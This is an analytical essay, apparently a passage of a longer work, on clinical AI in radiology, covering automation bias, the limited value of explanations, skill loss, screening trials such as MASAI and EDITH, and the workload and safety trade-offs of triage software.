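Two experiments measured how wrong suggestions affected readers with different amounts of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with software and once without. On some scans, the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

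The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the other experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), as the clearest estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

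| Readers' experience | Brain scans rated normal, no software | Same scans, with a false alarm | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.3% | 23.3% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 60.0% | 46.7% | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 63.3% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted the false aneurysms completely, but each figure for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings. On mammograms, even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the last two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. A rating that is off by one step is also not necessarily a missed cancer. Nobody knows whether the effect would be larger or smaller with real products that make mistakes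 less often. Radiologists might be less suspicious of such a product, but they would also see fewer wrong suggestions.

A hospital cannot assume that experience protects its senior staff from being harmed by AI assistance in their diagnostic accuracy. Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience did not reliably predict who benefited from AI assistance.

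Wrong suggestions can also affect a reader's confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their first reading after seeing the software's output. When they changed the rating, it was often because the software had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the software more than their own first judgement, and a resident who becomes more confident without seeing anything new has less reason to look again.

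### What explanations add

An explanation might counter this pull by showing the clinician that the software had a bad reason for its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

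| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have reversed the full loss.

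The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations should have served as a warning, like the map of the printed label in the earlier mobile X-ray example. But Jabbour's participants were not radiologists, and they may not have realised from a coloured patch over a rib that the model was reacting to bone density. Specialists might be better at recognising this.

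Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, looked more closely at when explanations help. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. The software suggested one finding for each X-ray, and 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

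Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, which is a separate matter from whether the diagnosis was right. An explanation can describe a real shadow accurately and still attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues therefore distinguish four situations:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis wrong | Revealing: the bad reasons expose the error | Misleading: the good reasons hide the error |
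| Diagnosis right | Confusing: the bad reasons cast doubt on a right answer | Convincing: the good reasons support a right answer |

Averaged over all cases, explanations made no significant difference. In the revealing and convincing situations, participants who saw a heat map and text together were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. In the misleading situation, written explanations made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong diagnosis. Written explanations were also the most popular. Participants thought the software with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the software with text, although both were equally accurate.

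Explanations can help only if they are visibly worse when the software is wrong. Heat maps largely did not meet this condition in the earlier study of chest X-ray models at a new hospital.

The format of an explanation can also raise average accuracy without helping clinicians catch the software's errors. In a randomised experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to tell apart. Across all eight X-rays, average accuracy was about five percentage points higher with boxes, but the whole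 gain came from cases in which the advice was right. Physicians also agreed with boxed advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either format is better than none.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups, which either worked alone or saw a model's answer, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2% compared with working alone and by 7.2% compared with the bare answer. The comparison of several diagnoses did clearly worse than step-by-step reasoning. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is large for an explanation, but an average cannot show how physicians responded when the reasoning was fluent and wrong, the situation in which Kayser's participants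 had trouble with text.

### Explanations, validation or readable models

Researchers draw three conclusions from this evidence. Some think explanations, even imperfect ones, help clinicians catch errors. Others think explanations give false reassurance and that medicine should rely on thorough testing instead. A third group thinks developers should build interpretable models for medicine rather than explain opaque ones.

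The best evidence for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, some with software that gave only its answer and others with software that also showed a heat map. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that the false alarm rate fell from about 32% to about 23%. In a screening programme, where nearly everyone is healthy, that would spare many people further tests.

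*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* builds on this result. It argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation, because clinicians already rely on colleagues who often cannot say how they really reached a judgement. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, unlike a heat map, a radiologist who gives a bad reason can answer questions about it and has a track record with colleagues. But the article's main claim is about results, and Senoner's results are good.

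Designs that make the clinician compare alternatives also have some support. Ud Din and colleagues report that the only two studies with positive safety results used such designs. One showed 10 clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of marking the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) also used examples for pneumothorax and found that experts approved the software's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. These results are promising but small. The largest study behind the review's preference for example-based explanations had 118 participants, none of them medical experts.

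Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that thorough validation, at the developer's own hospital and elsewhere, can show whether a model is reliable while avoiding the problems that explanations bring. Several findings support them. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions on mammograms, in which heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. In another study, of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Eye-tracking showed that physicians did not look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe. When 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours, the software's answer raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to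 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

During validation, a developer could have found a bias like the one in Jabbour's model by comparing its accuracy in patients over and under 80, before any clinician used it. The clinicians were misled even though the explanations they saw showed signs of the problem.

Validation measures a model's average performance across a group of patients, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. A model that is right for 95% of patients at several hospitals is still wrong for one in twenty, and clinicians cannot tell from its test results which patients those are. Validation on ordinary images also does not measure how the model performs on images that someone has altered. To judge an individual case, a clinician needs a way to tell likely errors from likely correct answers. The model's own confidence may do this better than a heat map,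 at least on unaltered images.

Rudin (2019) argues for readable models, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with heat maps. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model but not why. If it highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist will search there, find something suspicious and assume that the model responded to the same thing. The model may have reacted to a ruler or a pen mark in that area instead. A readable model, such as a concept-based one, avoids this guesswork.

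Chanda and colleagues built a model of this kind. It looks for named signs of melanoma and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. They then had 116 clinicians diagnose skin images in stages:

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

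The model's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy, and adding an explanation did not improve it significantly further. The explanation raised their confidence by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. They also agreed with slightly more of the model's mistakes, although this increase could be due to chance. Because trust rose without a significant gain in accuracy, these results count against treating trust as the goal.

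The clinicians' explanations for the same mole overlapped very little with each other, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The model's explanations overlapped with the clinicians' about as much, at 0.27. A dermatologist who disagrees with the model's reasons therefore has little reason to conclude that the diagnosis is wrong, because two dermatologists would disagree about as much.

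A later experiment was more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The improvement is statistically significant but amounts to roughly one more correct image for every two dermatologists, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. Some of the gain may also have come from seeing the same images a second time. A fairer design would show half of the participants the explanations first.

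In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts used an interpretable model that scores named features and shows typical examples. They trusted its wrong predictions more when the predictions came with explanations. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is in the same direction as that of the larger 2024 melanoma study.

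These experiments do not refute Rudin's objection that an explanation added afterwards may misrepresent the model, because they tested how people react to explanations, not whether the explanations were true. They do undermine the hope that a true explanation will be enough for a clinician to spot a mistake. A readable model may be more valuable to the developers and auditors who examine it before use, since they have time to check thousands of images to see whether it relies on rulers and pen marks.

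The evidence favours giving most of the weight to validation. Explanations deserve some weight where a manufacturer has shown that w falls for that product and that group of users. Senoner's result and the designs that compare alternatives are reasons to keep working on explanations. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* suggests that no single format is enough, because different explanations expose different errors. In its interviews about software that determines how far a cancer has spread, radiologists could use one format to check individual lesions but not the overall logic of the staging. They most trusted the format that resembled their own reasoning, which is also the kind most likely to make a wrong answer convincing.

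### Loss of skill

A clinician can only catch an error by judging the case independently, and routine use of software may erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark such growths on the screen, and compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

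A drop of six percentage points within months is large, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the study compared two periods rather than running a randomised trial. The patients or the workload may have changed between the periods in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The doctors may also have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. Colonoscopy also differs from radiology because the doctor has to steer the camera and search at the same time, and cannot go back to a stored image.

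Nobody knows whether explanations slow or speed up the loss of diagnostic skill. They might teach trainees what to look for, or they might lead trainees to rely on the software instead of looking for themselves. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they became better judges of the software, grew tired of its explanations or lost the habit of reasoning for themselves. This gap matters more because the least experienced readers were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. If trainees use software from their first day, some may never acquire the judgement that partly protected the senior readers.

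Loss of skill also undermines other safeguards, because radiologists have to read without the software when it defers a difficult case to them or when a hospital switches it off after a fault. A study that tests clinicians only with the software running would not detect this loss.

### Altered images and explanations together

An explanation could be especially valuable when someone has tampered with an image, because the software may then report a disease that the radiologist cannot see. But it could also be especially harmful, because the attacker may have altered the explanation too. Testing this would require showing clinicians altered images with the software's answers and explanations, and recording their diagnoses. No published study appears to have done so.

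Several experiments address part of this question. Zhou and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with added or removed tumours, but asked only whether the images were real. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists diagnosed 720 breast examinations blurred to different degrees. The aim was to compare radiologists with software, not to test explanations, and blurring is not an attack. In the saliency study, radiologists failed to pick out altered chest X-rays, but they did not diagnose them. The radiologists who rated the maps of robust models judged how well the maps pointed to disease.

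The closest test of a manipulated explanation involved insulin dosing rather than images. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* gave clinicians the software's recommended insulin dose for 10 cases, each with an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled. This tests whether people notice bad reasons for unaltered advice, whereas an attacker would try to get bad advice accepted by supplying good reasons for it.

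Without such a study, the results on ordinary images are an unsafe guide to what happens under attack. In Kayser's experiment, misleading explanations arose by chance in some of the cases, but an attacker who controls both the diagnosis and the explanation can try to produce them every time. If the attack succeeds, the software's accuracy on the altered images is zero, and the formula for the clinician's accuracy reduces to 1 − w. With no right answers to follow, an explanation that raises average accuracy in normal use by making clinicians follow the software more often would only do harm. If the changes to the image are invisible, the clinician can at least check the stated reasons against it, as in the earlier example of the ragged border.

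## What it takes to reduce clinicians' workload

Clinicians have to look at an image to check the software's reasons against it, but hospitals often buy the software to reduce how much looking clinicians do. The software can save work by reducing the number of people who read each examination, shortening each reading, or clearing some examinations without a human reading them. These savings differ in how much human checking they remove and in how strong the evidence for them is.

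### How many reads triage can save

With double reading, 10,000 mammograms need 20,000 reads. If software sends the 9,000 least suspicious ones to a single radiologist and the other 1,000 to two, the radiologists do 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 reads, a cut of 45%. In general, if a share s of the examinations gets one reader instead of two,

saving = s / 2

The saving therefore cannot exceed 50% as long as a human reads every examination. The table shows four arrangements for 10,000 examinations, excluding the extra reads that settle disagreements.

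| Who reads | Human reads | Compared with double reading | Compared with single reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for all | 20,000 | no change | 100% more |
| One reader for 90%, two for 10% | 11,000 | 45% fewer | 10% more |
| One reader for all, software as second reader | 10,000 | 50% fewer | no change |
| No reader for 70%, two for 30% | 6,000 | 70% fewer | 40% fewer |

In breast screening in the United States, and for most chest X-rays and CT scans anywhere, each examination already has only one reader. Triage to one reader therefore saves no work, and giving suspicious cases a second reader adds work. With single reading, a hospital can save time only by reading examinations faster or leaving some unread.

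### The Swedish trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce the number of readings comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on how suspicious it looked, and helped them detect cancers.

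Reading workload fell by 44%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). By the formula above, the software must have sent roughly 88% of the mammograms to a single reader.

The main question was whether screening would miss more cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

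| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The interval includes both no difference and an 18% increase, which would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction that some reports described. It is good evidence that radiologists could do 44% fewer reads without a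 large rise in missed cancers, but weak evidence that missed cancers fell.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening round, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary.

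Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. The radiologists' experience may matter most, because when only one person reads a mammogram, that reader must catch the software's mistakes alone. In the experiments on automation bias, inexperienced readers were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions.

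### The British trial

Britain is now testing similar arrangements in a larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which has no results yet. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun and that the organisers would invite nearly 700,000 women. Cambridgeshire was the first of 30 sites to start, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

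The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups, with all women screened on a given clinic day joining the same randomly chosen group. In the first, two experts read each mammogram as usual. In the second, one expert reads it and the software then acts as the second reader. In the third, the software reads it first, then one expert reads it if the software's score is low and two if it is high. The experts in this third group know the software's result, so their reading is not independent of it. Disagreements over whether to recall a woman go to a third expert or a panel, as does every mammogram with a very high score. In all three groups, at least one human reads every mammogram.

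Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random from several, so EDITH can test whether the Swedish result holds for other products and machines. The trial will also test whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Even two extra recalls per 1,000 would be a burden, because about 2.1 million women in Britain have breast screening each year and 4,200 more of them would go to assessment clinics.

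The researchers will do the main analysis before they know the number of interval cancers, because counting them requires a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Early results can show how many cancers the software helps to find and how many reads it saves, but not whether more cancers are missed when it is used.

The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment to the EDITH trial but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*Real potential but not a quick fix*). The timetable supports this warning, because enrolment is due to run until November 2028 and Xinhua reports that the NHS will change its procedures only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. When the government announced the trial's funding, the College's president, Katharine Halliday, said that AI "carries major risks"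 and that expert clinical oversight would be essential (*RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*).

### Less time for each read

A hospital with one reader per scan can still benefit from software that makes that reader faster. Paramasamy and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam published a large study of this in *Radiology* in September 2026. They compared 19,190 chest CT examinations from the year before the hospital introduced Veye Lung Nodules with 20,133 from the year after, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*. The median reporting time fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. DeepHealth now sells the lung nodule software under its own name.

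The average hides large differences, some of them reported by Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging*:

| Examinations | Change in median reporting time |
|---|---|
| All chest CT | −14.6% |
| Read by thoracic radiologists | −25.0% |
| Read by general radiologists | −2.6% |
| Scans timed to the heartbeat | −41.1% |
| Emergency department scans | +7.1% |

Saving 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans a year would free about 1,030 hours, which fits the researchers' estimate of half a full-time post. But the study had no control group, so anything else that changed between the two years could also have shortened reporting. Reporting time for scans timed to the heartbeat fell by nearly 12 minutes, which suggests that something else did change. Doctors mostly order these scans to look at the heart and large vessels, so software for lung nodules is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The study also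 measured time from opening the scan to signing the report, including any interruptions, and the researchers did not check whether the faster reports were as accurate.

A randomised trial in Seoul avoided the main weakness of the Dutch study and found that AI did not significantly change reading time. Hwang and colleagues assigned 911 adults without symptoms to have their low-dose chest CT read with or without a nodule tool (AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*). Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* reports that readings with AI took an average of 15 seconds longer, which was not a significant difference. Radiologists with AI found nodules in 52.9% of people, against 32.6% without it, and recommended twice as many follow-up scans, which would also have to be read. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted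 Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) adds that doctors diagnosed no lung cancer in either group during the reported follow-up, but the trial was too small to show whether the extra nodules will matter.

Laboratory studies had suggested larger time savings. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review of tools for lung screening, includes one experiment in which the median reading time fell from 160 to 86 seconds and another in which the mean fell from 132 to 98 seconds. Readers in a laboratory can concentrate on nodules, but in a hospital they also have to examine the rest of the chest, write the report and answer the telephone, so faster nodule detection shortens only part of their work.

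Time savings may also be delayed. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied lung nodule software at two Beijing hospitals and concluded that reporting can slow down while radiologists get used to the system, then speed up. *AI-Assisted Decision Support and Radiologist Efficiency in CT Lung Cancer Screening* likewise reports larger gains among radiologists who read more scans with the software. Their median dictation times fell by 9% to over 70%.

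In the same study, dictation took longer when radiologists disagreed with the software, because they had to document the disagreement. This gives a busy radiologist a reason to agree, in addition to any automation bias. If a hospital measures only speed, radiologists who accept the software's output uncritically could appear efficient.

### Reports that start as drafts

Software that writes a draft report could save more time than software that marks nodules, because writing takes up more of the day. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Rad AI co-founder Jeff Chang says reporting takes up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's working time. According to the article, Rad AI's product saves about an hour per nine-hour shift by turning a radiologist's dictated findings into the summary at the end of the report. Rad AI sells the product, so both figures need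 independent confirmation.

On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released results for its drafting software, First Read, from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had started as First Read drafts, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). With First Read, clinically significant discrepancies were 45% lower for CT and 31% lower for chest X-rays (Yesil, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, 2026).

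These are large improvements, and blinding the reviewers was a good precaution. But Aidoc has an obvious interest in the result, and the percentages are relative. A 45% reduction in CT reports with a significant discrepancy could mean a drop from 4% to 2.2%, or from 1% to 0.55%. The results also cover only the quality of reports, not the time radiologists spent on them, and Yesil notes that time savings from drafts still have to be demonstrated in practice.

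Whether they will depends on how many drafts need correcting. Suppose that a radiologist takes three minutes to write a report from nothing, one minute to check a good draft and four minutes to find and repair the faults in a bad one. If p is the share of good drafts, the average time in minutes is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

This is less than three minutes only if more than a third of the drafts are good. With these invented times, the worst of the models that Dr Hong compared (28% acceptable output) would slow the radiologist down slightly, to 3.2 minutes, and the best (67%) would cut the time to 2.0 minutes. The one minute for a good draft also assumes that the radiologist still reads the image properly. A radiologist who only proofreads the text would save more time but would no longer check the draft independently.

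### Examinations that nobody reads

Clinicians' workload falls most when the software clears normal examinations by itself. Where each examination has a single reader, as with chest X-rays, this is also the only way to reduce the number of reads.

The Danish study of 1,529 patients' chest X-rays, mentioned earlier, estimated how much work this would save. The researchers ran the software on stored images, so no patient went without a human read. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. It would also have cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%. One of those 10 showed a critical finding, but the hospitals' own radiologists had missed a larger share of the critical cases. Of the 130 X-rays the software would have cleared, one in 13 was abnormal, because most X-rays in the study were abnormal. In a clinic with healthier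 patients, that proportion would be lower.

The saving in time would be smaller than 7.8%, since a clearly normal X-ray is usually the quickest kind to read.

Software can clear more examinations if a hospital accepts more missed disease. The earlier example of 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence shows how steep the exchange is:

| Sensitivity | Examinations cleared unread | Patients with the disease among them |
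|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,920 | 10 |
| 99% | about 5,870 | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 2,950 | 0.1 |

Reducing the number of missed patients from ten to one lowers the number of cleared examinations by about 3,050, and reducing it to one in every 100,000 patients lowers the number cleared by another 2,920. A manufacturer can therefore advertise a high sensitivity or a large reduction in workload, and hospitals should ask for both figures at the same threshold.

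A study of Norwegian breast screening estimated a much larger reduction in workload than the Danish study did. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), Moshina and colleagues tested commercial software on 30,724 stored examinations made with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of breast imaging. If radiologists read only the examinations the software rated high-risk, the number of human reads would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

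With two reads per woman, the workload can fall by at most 50% if every woman is still to have a reader. A 70% cut would leave 6,000 of the 20,000 reads for 10,000 women, so at least 4,000 examinations would have no reader. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, as in the Swedish control group, 2.7% of the 50 cancers among 10,000 women would be missed, which is one or two. But these figures too were calculated from stored images, with no attacker and no new equipment. Vara's certificate nevertheless allows software to clear mammograms.

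Trials with patients have so far tested less drastic uses of chest X-ray software. In *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre), five NHS hospitals used the software to put abnormal X-rays first in the queue, while staff still read them all. The software analysed 93,326 X-rays, and 558 patients had lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, which is not a significant difference. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, explains in a statement from the London hospital trust UCLH (2026) that the delay comes after the report, in telling the patient and finding a CT appointment and a clinic slot.

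The software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of the X-rays. Some of those disagreements must have been false alarms by the software, and others findings the radiologists had missed. Still, the rate should concern any hospital that plans to clear X-rays without a radiologist reading them. The hospital first needs to know how often the software labels an X-ray normal when a radiologist does not, and which of them is right.

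### What the savings cost

Every disagreement takes time to review. In the NHS chest X-ray trial, expert radiologists and radiographers reviewed discrepancies 28,000 times, which would take 467 hours at one minute per review. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its detections are true.

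In double reading, disagreements between the two readers go to arbitration. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports on a British study in which screening software led to more recalls and more arbitration than human readers but still reduced the total workload. The workload can fall even if arbitration rises sharply. For example, if software replaces the second reader for 10,000 mammograms and arbitrations rise from 300 to 1,000, total human reads still fall from 20,300 to 11,000. However, arbitration takes longer than an ordinary read and needs the most experienced staff, whose time is usually the scarcest.

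Software also saves less work when it cannot read every case. EDITH's software cannot read mammograms of women with breast implants, or those without the four standard views, so these go to two human readers whichever group the woman is in. If the software cannot read 5% of 10,000 mammograms and 90% of the rest go to one reader, radiologists do 11,450 reads, compared with 11,000 if it could read them all. The stricter deferral rule from the earlier example, which combined three checks and deferred a quarter of all cases, would raise the total to 13,250 reads. The saving would then be 34%, compared with 45% if no cases were deferred.

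Reading explanations takes time too. If a radiologist spends 10 seconds on the explanation in each of 11,000 reads, the total is about 31 hours. The next table adds up the extra time for 10,000 mammograms, assuming an ordinary read takes one minute. The figures for deferred cases and extra recalls are also assumptions, and a hospital would need to replace them with its own.

| Item | Radiologists' hours |
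|---|---|
| Saved by 9,000 fewer reads | 150 |
| Spent on explanations, 10 seconds per read | −31 |
| Spent on deferred cases, 450 extra reads | −8 |
| Spent on 20 extra recalls, 30 minutes each | −10 |
| Net saving | about 101 |

A third of the time saved is lost, mostly to explanations. If explanations took 49 seconds per read, they alone would use up all 150 hours. Explanations have seldom helped clinicians catch errors, so a programme might show them only when the reader asks, or only when the reader disagrees with the software.

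None of this includes the time staff spend installing the software, monitoring it and investigating its errors. The software also has to save time for the clinicians whom patients are waiting to see. Freeing up a general radiologist's time in one town, for example, does not shorten the queue for breast specialists in another.

### What has to replace the missing reader

A human reader checks the image as well as the diagnosis. She may notice that the image is blurred, belongs to another patient or shows unusual anatomy, and she can still see a tumour after an invisible change has been made to fool the software. Removing her read removes all of these checks. The effect depends on how many readers remain.

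When triage sends a mammogram to one reader instead of two, an attacker who lowers the software's score removes only the second reader. In the Dutch screening programme, an attacker who pushed every cancer into single reading would have hidden the roughly 12% that only the second readers found. The true figure could be higher if the remaining reader can see the low score and trusts it. When software clears mammograms without a human reading them, the same attack hides every cancer on which it succeeds. Distribution shift can do similar harm without an attacker. If a new scanner slightly lowers all the scores, some mammograms lose their second read under triage, and some cancers go undiagnosed where software clears mammograms alone.

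Software that clears examinations thus needs much stronger evidence of robustness than software that assists a reader. The most relevant test is whether an attacker, or an ordinary fault such as blur, can make the software clear an image that shows disease. Average robust accuracy does not measure this, because it mixes missed disease with false alarms, which at least lead to a human read. Digital fingerprints would also help expose images altered between the scanner and the software. The software should refuse inputs unlike those used to test it, as EDITH does for implants. That is easy when the problem is noted in the patient's record, and much harder with rare anatomy that nobody has recorded.

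Monitoring has to find what the tests missed, but it is slow. Suppose that the software clears 7,000 of every 10,000 mammograms and misses one cancer in every 5,000 that it clears, roughly the rate implied by the Norwegian estimate. If radiologists re-read a random 5% of the cleared mammograms, they would find ten missed cancers only after the programme had screened about 1.4 million women. Waiting for interval cancers gives a more complete count but takes two or three years.

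A programme can detect some problems much sooner by monitoring the share of examinations that the software clears. If this share is normally 70%, it will typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points by chance in batches of 1,000, so a jump to 75% is a clear sign that something has changed. The programme could also test the software after every update on a fixed set of mammograms with confirmed cancer, including some altered copies. Neither check would reveal an attack on only a few women. Protection against such an attack depends on the robustness of the software and the security of the programme's systems.

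Reducing clinicians' workload also requires enough radiologists to take over when the software fails. If the software clears 70% of mammograms and sends the rest to two readers, radiologists do 6,000 reads per 10,000 women. If a fault forces the programme to switch the software off, they have to do 20,000. A hospital that has cut its staff to match the lower workload cannot do this, and may keep faulty software running instead. Hospitals therefore have to keep some of the saved time as spare capacity, and radiologists have to stay in practice.

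### Explanations when nobody looks at the image

If no one reads an examination, an explanation cannot help anyone overrule the software in time. A program could send examinations with unusual explanations to a radiologist, but an attacker who knows about this check can try to alter the explanation too.

A normal result is also hard to explain with a picture. A heat map marks the areas that suggest disease, and on a mammogram that the software classifies as normal there may be nothing to mark. A blank map looks the same whether the breast is healthy or the software missed a tumour. A concept-based model offers a little more, because it can record a low score for each sign of cancer it was built to detect. If the score for a mass was 0.02 and a mass is later found in the same place, investigators at least know which step failed.

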